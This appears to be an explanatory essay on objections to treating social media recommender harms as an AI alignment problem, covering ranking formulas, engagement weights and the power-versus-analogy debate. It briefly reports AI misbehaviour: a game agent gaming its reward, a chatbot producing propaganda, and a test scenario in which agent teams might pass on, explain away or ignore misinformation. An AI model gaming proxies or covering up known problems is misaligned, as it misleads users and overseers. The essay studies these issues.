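# Objections to treating the harms of recommender systems as a technical alignment problem

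## How recommender systems rank posts and what "misaligned" means here

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. On social media, it produces the feed, the scrolling list users see when they open the app. Since about 2019, some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have described these feeds as misaligned AI, meaning software that maximises a measurable quantity, engagement, at the expense of what people value. This view is the alignment framing. Some scholars of AI ethics and some people within AI safety have objected to it, and much of the disagreement is about how a feed gets its order and whose wishes that order should serve.

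Recommender systems are older than the debate over their harms. Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies adopted the idea only in the 2010s. This history comes from *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a March 2023 essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By the 2010s, ranking met a practical need. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds.

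### From candidates to a feed

Platforms build a feed in stages because careful predictions take too much computing to run on every available post. The first stage, candidate selection, uses a filter that takes little computing and only has to be roughly accurate. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model picks about 500 posts for closer scoring.

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to put numbers on the later stages too. A January 2026 release laid out the structure, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the release of the working weights to 13 August 2026. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, on a fresh request the software gathers a few thousand posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from accounts they don't follow.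 It keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts and shows 35. The extra posts replace any that fail a later check on whether X may show them at all.

To score each candidate post, models estimate the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it, watch it through or hide it. Meta says Facebook's ranking system contains more than 100 prediction models. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chances that the user will mute, block or report. The predictions are all based on records of how similar users have treated similar posts. If angry posts draw comments from people like this user, the model will learn that pattern from the data and reproduce it, without engineers writing in a theory of what holds attention. Individual predictions are mostly poor. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little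 over 5% on TikTok. But in aggregate, the predictions are good enough to find posts that will appeal to a great many people.

The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, which sets how much that kind of interaction counts, and adds up the products to get the post's score. In the August 2026 release, X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. Many people wrongly concluded from these weights that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that the weight for a report multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the order at all.

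A single prolific favourite author could fill a feed sorted purely by score, so platforms adjust the ranking. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by 0.4375, down to a floor of 0.25. It also cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 25%, and it can raise one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place to give it a chance to collect some reactions. On Facebook, Meta lowers posts that its models classify as problematic, spreads out posts from the same source, and finally adds recommended posts and advertisements. These adjustments can take up more of the code than the engagement score, but Narayanan still regards the score as the core of the system, and the adjustments start from the order it produces.

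### What the platforms have optimised for

A recommender system's objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune it to increase. On social media, this has nearly always been some blend of engagement signals. Narayanan defines engagement as any score built only from users' moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and watch time. Engagement is practical to use because platforms get feedback on every post they show. When ranking a post, they can't measure whether it will leave the user better off or keep that user on the app for another year. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. The blend of signals differs between platforms and has changed over the years, so a claim about "what the algorithm optimises" should state the period it covers.

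YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012. After clickbait thumbnails spread, many of them sexualised, it switched to expected watch time, which is how long the model predicts a user will watch. Narayanan still described this as YouTube's main objective in March 2023. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. TikTok has disclosed less. According to Narayanan, also writing in March 2023, it optimises for a combination of likes, comments and play time, and watching a video to the end is a strong signal. He sees the continued dominance of videos under 15 seconds, which people finish more often, as indirect evidence of this.

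Facebook has changed its objective more visibly. In 2010 it used a hand-written formula called EdgeRank, in which engineers set how much a photo counted relative to a text post and newer posts ranked higher. Machine learning replaced the formula, and in January 2018 the company announced a new goal, "meaningful social interactions". Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) named the primary objective as "long-term value", which the company gauged by asking people whether a post had been worth their time. Meta's public description as of March 2026 still gives that objective and describes the surveys, but the ranking still relies mostly on predicted engagement. Meta groups its prediction models by how well they indicate value, and it makes the most use of the top group, which includes the models for clicks, shares and viewing time. The model that predicts whether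 a user will find a post worth their time is in a lower group.

### Facebook's interaction formula

The 2018 objective is unusually well documented, because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021. From these and from the company's public statements Narayanan pieced together the form of the calculation:

score = closeness × [w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + …]

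Each P is a predicted probability for one user and one post. Each w is a weight that Facebook employees set, and "closeness" adjusts for the user's relationship to the person who posted.

CNN obtained an internal note with the weights for the first half of 2018. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A reshare or message was significant if it came with about five or more distinct words, or with a photo or video. Points were multiplied by 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and by 0.3 for those between strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), gives the same values except for event replies. In 2020 Facebook cut the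 weight of a reshare to 1.5 after linking viral posts to misinformation.

A small example shows how much one such number can affect a ranking. Two posts compete for the top of a feed, and the example ignores closeness and every interaction except likes and reshares. Post A, a friend's holiday photograph, has a like probability of 0.20 and a reshare probability of 0.002. Post B, a political accusation, has a like probability of 0.05 and a reshare probability of 0.01. A like is worth 1 throughout.

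| Weight of a reshare | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (2018, with added text or media) | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 | B |
| 5 (2018, without added text) | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | A |
| 1.5 (2020) | 0.20 + 0.003 = 0.203 | 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.065 | A |

The predictions are the same in every row. Post B ranks above post A once a reshare is worth more than 18.75 likes, and the users' behaviour doesn't determine whether the weight should be above or below that number.

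People chose those weights, and the documents show part of how they did it. Facebook built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and found that they cared more about who responded than how. It also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments to estimate how many more original posts people would write in return. The weights therefore reflected both what users called meaningful and what would get them to post, which the company wanted. Public relations was also a factor. According to Metz, the July 2020 proposal to set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero followed a discussion with communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

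Other platforms' weights also look like company choices. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that when Twitter published its formula in March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet. A reply's weight was therefore 54 times a like's. By August 2026, it was ten times a like's. Some of the difference may reflect changes in the models, because weights also compensate for how common each action is. But Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept the weights separate from its code because staff adjusted them so often. X seems to have kept adjusting them since the name change. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that tracks X's releases, lists five successive values for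 "not interested" between August 2026 and the end of that autumn, from −43.2 to −55.72.

### Bandits and long horizons

The weights determine which actions count. The system's time horizon is a separate design choice, and much of the worry about recommenders depends on it.

A bandit is a learning method that usually shows the item with the best expected immediate reward, and occasionally shows an unfamiliar item to learn how people respond. It ignores later effects on the user. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines must play them to learn which pays best. A contextual bandit also takes the user's circumstances into account. Narayanan describes platforms using contextual bandits to automate some of their A/B tests, in which engineers give a random subset of users a changed version of the app and compare their behaviour with everyone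 else's.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts so that high-reward actions become more frequent. A bandit is the simplest case, with a horizon of one step. With a long horizon, the system is trained on the rewards from a whole sequence of steps, so an action that lowers the immediate reward can still be the better choice if it leads to high enough rewards later. A bandit maximises the expected value of the first reward, r₁. A long-horizon learner maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The two objectives are the same when γ = 0.

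Suppose a user watches four minutes of cooking videos a night. If shown another cooking video tonight, they would keep watching four minutes a night. If shown the first episode of a lurid serial, they would watch only three minutes tonight but five minutes on each of the next six nights. A bandit picks the cooking video because it compares only tonight's minutes. A learner that counts the whole week equally picks the serial, which brings 33 minutes instead of 28. That total is the same whether the user has found something they like or the serial has changed what they want, which is a preference shift.

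Optimising for engagement over a longer period can also benefit the user. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A system that measured only the same evening's taps would miss the later decline. The ranking method described above, which predicts reactions to each post and sorts by the total, has the same short horizon as the bandit. One partial exception is a Meta model that predicts how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it. This prediction extends beyond the user's own next action, but only to what other people will do, and doesn't cover what the user will want next month.

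### Three meanings of "misaligned"

In AI research, alignment means making a system's behaviour match the values of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) apply this definition to recommenders, which have no single obvious principal. The platform owns the feed, the user reads it, and some of its effects reach people who have never opened the app. Stray and colleagues therefore define the task as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society. Those goals can conflict, so it helps to specify whose goals a feed is misaligned with.

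"Misaligned" can mean that a system departs from its designer's intent. Stray and colleagues give clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases. Designers trained recommenders to show whatever users were most likely to click, hoping for good articles, but got attention-grabbing headlines instead. They then turned to measures that were harder to game, such as how long a reader spent on the page before coming back.

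"Misaligned" can also mean that the system departs from what its user would endorse after some thought. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots, because the speaker doesn't look like her idea of an expert, and lingers on an angry video, which she later regrets. The platform records the angry video as the success. If the company wanted watch time, its software worked as intended, but the user still has reason to complain.

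A recommender system may also act against society's interest, even when its users have no complaint. Narayanan notes that some people who read election misinformation love it and would still love it after long reflection. The harm falls on others, so surveying those readers would not reveal it.

Facebook's 2018 change shows how one feed can pass the first of these tests and fail the other two. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed list reversing that decline as a goal of the new formula. The change worked by this standard, since tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, points out that the company's financial disclosures have for years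 warned investors that lower engagement could seriously harm revenue. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told the company that the quality of their feeds had gone down. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and several parties told Facebook that they feared for democracy in the long run. This testimony comes from interested parties and does not measure the formula's effect on politics, but it is the kind of evidence needed for the third test.

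The result of the first test, however, depends on what we take the designer's intent to be. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had said publicly that the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. By that standard, the formula failed its designer as well. A Facebook researcher wrote in November 2018 that the financial incentives the company's algorithms created for publishers did not appear to be "aligned with our mission". A company can have both a mission and a revenue target, and the phrase "designer's intent" leaves unclear which one the engineers were serving when they chose a weight.

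More recent work tends to set the designer's intent aside. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) uses "functional misalignment" for systems that perform as designed but still diverge from what users want on reflection and from collective welfare. Such systems are misaligned in the second and third senses but not the first. The term leaves open whether the remedy is a better measure of what people want or a change in who controls that measure.

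### The two objections

The power objection, which comes mainly from scholars of AI ethics, is that the alignment framing hides who sets the objective, who profits from it and who can change it. The analogy objection, raised by some AI safety researchers, is that recommenders are so different from superhuman agents that work on recommenders won't help control such agents.

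## The case for treating recommender harms as an alignment problem

Early in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes social media feeds as "an inkling of the fire we're playing with". He writes that the algorithms aren't particularly intelligent but directly influence billions of people. Engineers typically design them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item, and Russell holds that they do so partly by making users more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, though his argument doesn't depend on a consequence that severe.

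Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a purpose and the machine pursues it. He draws his objection from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had concluded by 1960 that nobody can define true human purposes completely and correctly. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then starved. For decades the problem did little damage, because machines were weak and mostly worked on toy problems in laboratories. He uses feeds to show that these limits no longer prevent harm.

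Russell also anticipates the reply that advertising revenue was an ignoble goal from the start. He imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The example shows that a disaster doesn't require a bad motive, but motives may still have mattered in the case of feeds, where by his own account the goal was revenue.

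Russell concedes that click-through algorithms "have no capacity to reason about human behavior" and don't know, in any meaningful sense, that humans exist. He thinks this strengthens his case, because if software this crude can do harm, a system that understood human psychology could do far more. People who raise the analogy objection think the same fact weakens his case.

### What an incomplete objective costs

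*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show when an incomplete objective does damage and when it is merely imperfect, which the Midas story leaves unclear. The paper calls content recommendation "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of the problem in practice. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can put only some of them into the machine's objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

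Their worked example is a feed whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents with the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Because community well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designer tells the system to maximise only A + B.

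This example uses round numbers, with zero as the lowest value any attribute can have. The feed starts out chronological, with high diversity and well-being.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

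The proxy rises at every stage. Total utility rises with it at first, so an early test of the new ranking would look like a success, but utility then falls and ends below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could trade a little of what remained for more of a measured attribute. They also prove that if the missing attributes can fall far enough, total utility eventually drops below any given level. This second result holds exactly when no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays above a fixed level.

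Both results assume that the system optimises a fixed proxy as far as possible. Real platforms retune their weights, as Facebook and X have done repeatedly, and the paper proposes a similar remedy. If the designer regularly revises the proxy in light of the current state, the system can produce value even under pessimistic assumptions about its behaviour. But this only helps if the designer notices that well-being is falling and cares about it. The paper's example assumes this by having the designer value community well-being as highly as advertising revenue.

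### Feeds as a place to practise

Two years earlier, Vendrov and Nixon had made a similar diagnosis in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written for effective altruists, people who try to find out where money and work do the most good. They concluded that readers with skills in computer science or product design should consider working on feeds, above all because the work would help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

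They called a recommender aligned if it serves users' values, especially those users would endorse on reflection. One of their examples is a monthly summary of how a user has divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, with a setting for the division the user would prefer. In another, people could tell the system about long-term goals, such as getting into college or seeing more of their friends, and it would adjust its recommendations slightly to suit.

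Vendrov and Nixon thought that aligning recommenders and aligning AGI share several technical problems. One is robustness against attack. Intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and companies trying to climb the search rankings already attack recommenders, with far greater resources than any team a company could hire to test its own system. Another is the shortage of good human judgments to train on. Platforms have plentiful feedback of varying quality from millions of people, which researchers could use to test methods for extending a few careful judgments to many cases. Vendrov and Nixon expected both kinds of system to need a better grasp of values expressed in ordinary language, and ways to explain their choices and ask people what they want. Designers of both also have to know how people's biases and limits affect their feedback, and recommenders have the largest datasets of real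 decisions for studying this.

The second part of the argument is that ideas tried on a widely used feed succeed or fail quickly, so researchers can discard bad ones sooner and develop better intuitions. Early successes should also attract money and people. This point was stronger in 2019 than it may now seem, because ChatGPT was more than three years away and alignment researchers were mostly testing their ideas in toy environments.

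Vendrov and Nixon also described how the work could backfire. People who came to trust well-behaved feeds might hand more decisions to AI, and the methods might then stop working above some level of capability. A company could use an objective meant to reduce anger to increase it instead. A partly aligned system might suppress anger that people have good reason to feel, for example over the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. But the objection they took most seriously was that companies would align their recommenders anyway, in which case altruists should spend their time on something else.

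### Why companies had not done it already

Vendrov and Nixon reasoned that if no one had built aligned feeds despite their apparent value, the feeds must be worth little commercially, be very hard to build, or be a public good, which rational firms underinvest in because others share the benefit. They settled on a combination of the last two. They cited as a precedent AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular for recognising images. Google neither invented nor funded it, but invested immense resources once it had worked. If aligned recommenders follow this pattern, companies will invest heavily in them as soon as someone shows they are practical and profitable, and outside researchers can only affect when that happens.

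Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for 3 to 5 years could bring wide adoption 3 years closer. In the most optimistic case, a single paper or prototype that took one to three person-years would bring it five years closer. In the most pessimistic case, the companies already had enough people on the problem and any further effort would be wasted. They also thought it fairly likely (around 30%) that their model was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis.

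To estimate the benefit to AGI alignment, they guessed from the technical overlap that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of the general alignment problem. They combined this with an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce the risk by about 1%, which gave a risk reduction of 0.01 to 0.1%. For the direct benefit, they assumed that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on the big platforms and that aligned feeds would make this time 1% better, which comes to a million years of healthy life annually.

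Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and he and his co-author could imagine worlds in which the share of the general problem was 0.1% or 90%. A range that wide gives almost no guidance, so the case depends on whether the sub-problems claimed to be shared actually are.

The case for treating recommender harms as an alignment problem depends less on those harms than the essay first implied. Its opening paragraphs blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. In October 2021, after the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had objected, the authors added a note that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative" and that their main argument didn't strongly depend on it. They were right about the argument, which requires only that feeds could be better than they are. That is a reason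 to improve feeds, but it doesn't show whether feeds caused the harms people blamed on them.

The essay's most testable claim is in the discussion below it. A reader suggested that the obstacle might be advertising, which rewards companies for keeping people on the app as long as possible. The reply was that most companies, if given "a robust and well-validated metric" of alignment with user value, would start optimising for it even at some cost to short-term growth or revenue. The evidence offered was Twitter's call for research on measuring the "health" of conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. These examples show that companies would look for new measures and change their rankings, but not how much revenue they would give up. The real test is what platforms did when they had better measures.

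A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender gave some support to the idea that a measure was missing. The commenter did not know how to tell whether a recommender was aligned with users' interests, and so could not tell whether the team was making progress. Few users rate what they watch, and users say they want uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows.

### Practice in persuading companies

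Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science communicator, welcomed Vendrov and Nixon's essay but thought it underestimated how hard the work would be. Whenever a platform changes its ranking, creators adapt their posts to exploit the change. He argued that aligning recommenders might even be harder than aligning AGI, because people would have to get the objective right without an AGI to help them. He still considered feeds a "perfect practice playground" for advocacy and policing as well as research. He wrote that safety researchers too often imagine that they will design AGI themselves, when getting the leading AI companies to agree to align it seems just as hard.

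Hoang's version of the framing can better answer both objections than Vendrov and Nixon's. Hoang treats getting a company's consent as part of the problem, whereas Vendrov and Nixon expect consent to follow once the method is good enough. Hoang's version also assumes only that the companies running feeds resemble those that will build superhuman agents, not that a feed resembles such an agent. This assumption could also be wrong, because a platform that depends on advertising has reasons to resist changes to its feed that might not apply to a company selling access to an advanced model.

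### One problem at two scales

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, whose doctorate Russell co-supervised, has gone furthest in treating present and future concerns as variants of one problem. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile published by a research fellowship programme, reports his view that AI systems may cause "harm or catastrophe by optimizing an incorrect objective" because nobody can write down everything that people value. When Filan (2021) asked him in a podcast interview how his work would reduce the risk of extinction, he replied that those benefits come as an extension of the benefits for near-term systems.

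This work concerns assistance games, mathematical models in which a person and an AI system share the goal of getting the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is. The system has to learn it from what the person does. Russell's proposals for safe AI have the same structure. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them.

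Hadfield-Menell told Filan that research on assistance games might let a designer at Facebook specify a richer goal than engagement, such as the kinds of content the company wants to recommend, and keep correcting the system as that goal changed. He also accepted the criticism that online systems mostly serve "system 1" preferences, the fast and intuitive reactions that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasts with slower, conscious reasoning. A click deserves little thought if it only opens an article, but more than people give it if it also determines which links will appear in future. He said one can describe this as a system misaligned with its users, or as users misaligned with what the system will do later.

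He said, however, that building today's systems as assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the risk from advanced AI, because existing methods couldn't track uncertainty about human goals well enough for a system that capable. He expected the models to be useful mainly for deciding which research to fund. This claim is more modest than Vendrov and Nixon's, and it doesn't require progress on feeds to carry over directly to advanced AI.

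Hadfield-Menell, Vendrov and Nixon then joined Jonathan Stray and Steven Adler in a proposal for the platforms. Earlier versions had appeared without Vendrov's and Nixon's names because their employer had decided to withhold them. The five found that companies usually notice an unwanted kind of content, such as clickbait, train a model to recognise it from examples that people have labelled, and adjust the ranking to show less of it. This has worked for a variety of problems, but only one at a time and often after the problem is widespread, and it favours the problems that designers and their friends notice. They proposed to develop shared measures of well-being, bring the people affected into the design, let systems learn values through continuing interaction, and ask users for considered judgments, for instance on a summary of their past month's viewing. Bringing in the people affected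 had a small precedent at a volunteer food delivery service, where drivers, donors, recipients and staff had built models of their own priorities, which then voted on how to match donations with recipients. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a later and larger review by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, still counted better measurements and "recommender controls that people use" among the open problems.

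### The framing in current research

Feeds have since become a common example in writing about far more capable systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates "proxy gaming" with YouTube and Facebook, and with an OpenAI experiment in which an agent playing a boat-racing game collected points instead of finishing the race.

Lerman proposes that functional misalignment arises because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so a model trained to predict behaviour learns mostly from them. The model's recommendations then shape the behaviour that engineers use to train the next version, which magnifies small initial differences. Lerman's evidence for this feedback effect includes MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs received most of the downloads,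 and a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings. MusicLab's ranking was not personalised, so this kind of distortion doesn't require a recommender that is sophisticated or learns about individual users.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (June 2026) separately defines a social sense of "misaligned", in which a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. This definition makes "misaligned" a fair word for feeds, but it also covers harms that arise because powerful people use AI for their own ends, which a better objective function would not fix.

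Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use recommender feeds as evidence about superintelligence. They argue that a system can match its specification perfectly, "values included", and still make things worse once it acts among others who adapt to it. Their first example is engagement-based recommendation, which they say produces polarisation as a by-product of success, citing a 2025 study by Milli and colleagues and a 2026 study by Germano and colleagues. This supports Russell's use of feeds as a warning but differs from his diagnosis. Correcting the objective won't be enough if users, creators and rival algorithms change their behaviour in response to a ranking. Trivedi and colleagues want researchers to study how the parties reach one stable arrangement rather than another.

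Recommenders are also used to test AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) asked teams of agents to build a news recommender that picks 50 articles from a pool of 90, half of which are misinformation. The teams had a safety goal of at most 5% misinformation in the list and a business goal of five million views. The researchers deliberately made the two goals incompatible. Even a ranking by actual views would reach only about 4.3 million, with misinformation in 72% of the places. The safety goal was also unreachable by itself, since the pool had only 45 accurate articles and even a perfect filter would leave five false ones in the list, or 10%. The researchers recorded whether any agent tested the finished recommender and noticed the misinformation, and whether it then tried to fix the problem, passed it on, explained it away or ignored it. The view counts are synthetic, so the 72%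 figure is not evidence about real audiences.

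## The objection that the framing hides corporate power and political choice

An objective is only incorrect relative to what somebody wanted from the system. Critics who raise the power objection think alignment researchers pass over this too quickly, and so describe a company's decision as an engineer's mistake. These critics usually combine three claims. The first is that a feed does what its owner wants, so nothing has malfunctioned. The second is that the phrase "human values" covers conflicting wishes, so whoever picks an objective makes a political choice. The third is that talking about alignment gives authority to engineers and companies and takes attention away from law, ownership and competition. A reader can accept any of these claims without the others, and they need different kinds of evidence.

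### A feed that works as intended

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper, sorted the field's problems by where in the design process something had gone wrong. It defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, published in 2024 but written by 2020, Raji and Dobbe compared several of these problems with earlier real failures. They object that the definition presupposes a well-meaning designer, when the people who control a system can set its priorities "in knowing direct opposition to the well-being of other, less influential actors". The 2016 definition doesn't count such harm as an accident, because the harm isn't unexpected.

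Raji and Dobbe's example involves a recommender, though the harm didn't come from ranking. Netflix released subscribers' viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and Arvind Narayanan and a colleague showed how to break the records' anonymity. Subscribers sued, and Netflix called off its contest. US law protects video records more strictly than most personal data, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that law. They contrast this with screen addiction, especially among the young, where companies faced less legal risk and had barely changed their decisions. They give the contrast only one sentence and don't establish what Netflix knew about its young viewers. The lawsuit supports their point better because a statute protected the subscribers, and improving the recommender's objective would not have given them the same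 protection.

In *The Means of Prediction*, the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) applies the claim to feeds. He argues that if an algorithm promotes outrage and so raises engagement and ad clicks, "the problem is not an optimization error", because outrage is good for profits even if it is bad for society. He compares the feed to a hiring algorithm that rules out applicants likely to have relatives to care for, and to an insurance algorithm that screens out people likely to fall chronically ill. In all three cases, the company gets what it wanted and other people are harmed.

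The MIT economist David Autor (2026), reviewing the book, agrees that the conflict is between Facebook's owners and the public. He extends the point to Grok, the chatbot that produced Nazi propaganda because, according to Elon Musk, it was "too compliant to user prompts". That comparison is less convincing, because Facebook earns money from engagement whatever provokes it, while Autor gives no reason to think that Nazi propaganda benefited Grok's owner. Grok's propaganda may be correctly described as an engineering failure.

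*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024), which appeared a year before Kasy's book, lists engagement-driven feeds among present-day variants of the danger that Stuart Russell calls a failure of value alignment. The two descriptions are compatible, because a feed can serve its owner's objective exactly and still depart from the objectives of nearly everyone else.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. They call whoever creates, runs and controls a system its operator. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. The difference consists of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. Direct alignment can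 fail at three points: the operator may misjudge what it wants, the operator may convey it badly, or the system may carry it out wrongly.

To illustrate the difference, Korinek and Balwit give an example with two endings. A man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In one ending he is dismayed. Direct alignment has failed, because he set too narrow a goal and didn't foresee the side effect. In the other he learns of the polarisation and doesn't change course. Social alignment has failed, because the system achieved the goal he gave it at other people's expense. The software, the objective and the polarisation (which the example assumes) are the same in both endings, so an investigator couldn't tell them apart by examining the feed and would have to find out what Mark knew and what he did about it.

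A company is harder to classify than Mark. It can begin in the first situation and move into the second once its own researchers report the side effect. Its staff may also disagree. In 2018, a Facebook researcher wrote that the new formula gave publishers incentives that did not fit the company's mission, but the formula stayed in place. So "the feed does what its owner wants" is a claim about a particular period, and the evidence for it is what platforms did after such warnings.

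The distinction also matters for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a feed, which assumes that the designer values advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D) equally but can't easily measure the last two. Suppose instead that a company can measure all four perfectly but cares about C and D only a fraction w as much as about A and B. It will tell the system to maximise A + B + w(C + D). Under the same limit as before, A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100, the system does best by setting A and B to 10/√(2 + 2w²) and C and D to w times that amount.

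| How much the company cares about C and D (w) | A and B, each | C and D, each | Total utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No row in the table contains a specification error. A company that cares nothing for diversity or well-being ends at the same point that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach through a failure of measurement, but better measures wouldn't change what this company does. Someone would have to raise w, or make the company behave as if w were higher. The table also partly supports the alignment researchers. With good measures, a company that cares half as much about its community as about its revenue would provide 19 of the 20 available units. Measurement can therefore do a great deal of good even if the owner isn't altruistic, as long as the owner isn't close to indifferent.

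Alignment researchers can answer that they never said feeds had malfunctioned. Jonathan Stray and his co-authors named society as one of the parties whose goals a recommender should serve, and Kristina Lerman's "functional misalignment" describes systems that perform as designed. That reply is fair for these authors, but others in the field define alignment by the builder's wishes. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes the aim as AI systems "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". By that standard, a feed that maximises engagement is a success if the company that built it wants engagement. Korinek and Balwit reviewed other well-known definitions and found that many do not specify whose goals count. Russell writes of objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own", and Brian Christian, in *The Alignment Problem*,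 of systems that "do what we want", but neither specifies who "we" are.

### Whose values

The usual way to align a system with many people is to combine their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this view as the thesis that an AI system with several principals should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. This is one of four linked theses, and the paper finds that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Critics of "human values" are therefore attacking a position that people hold.

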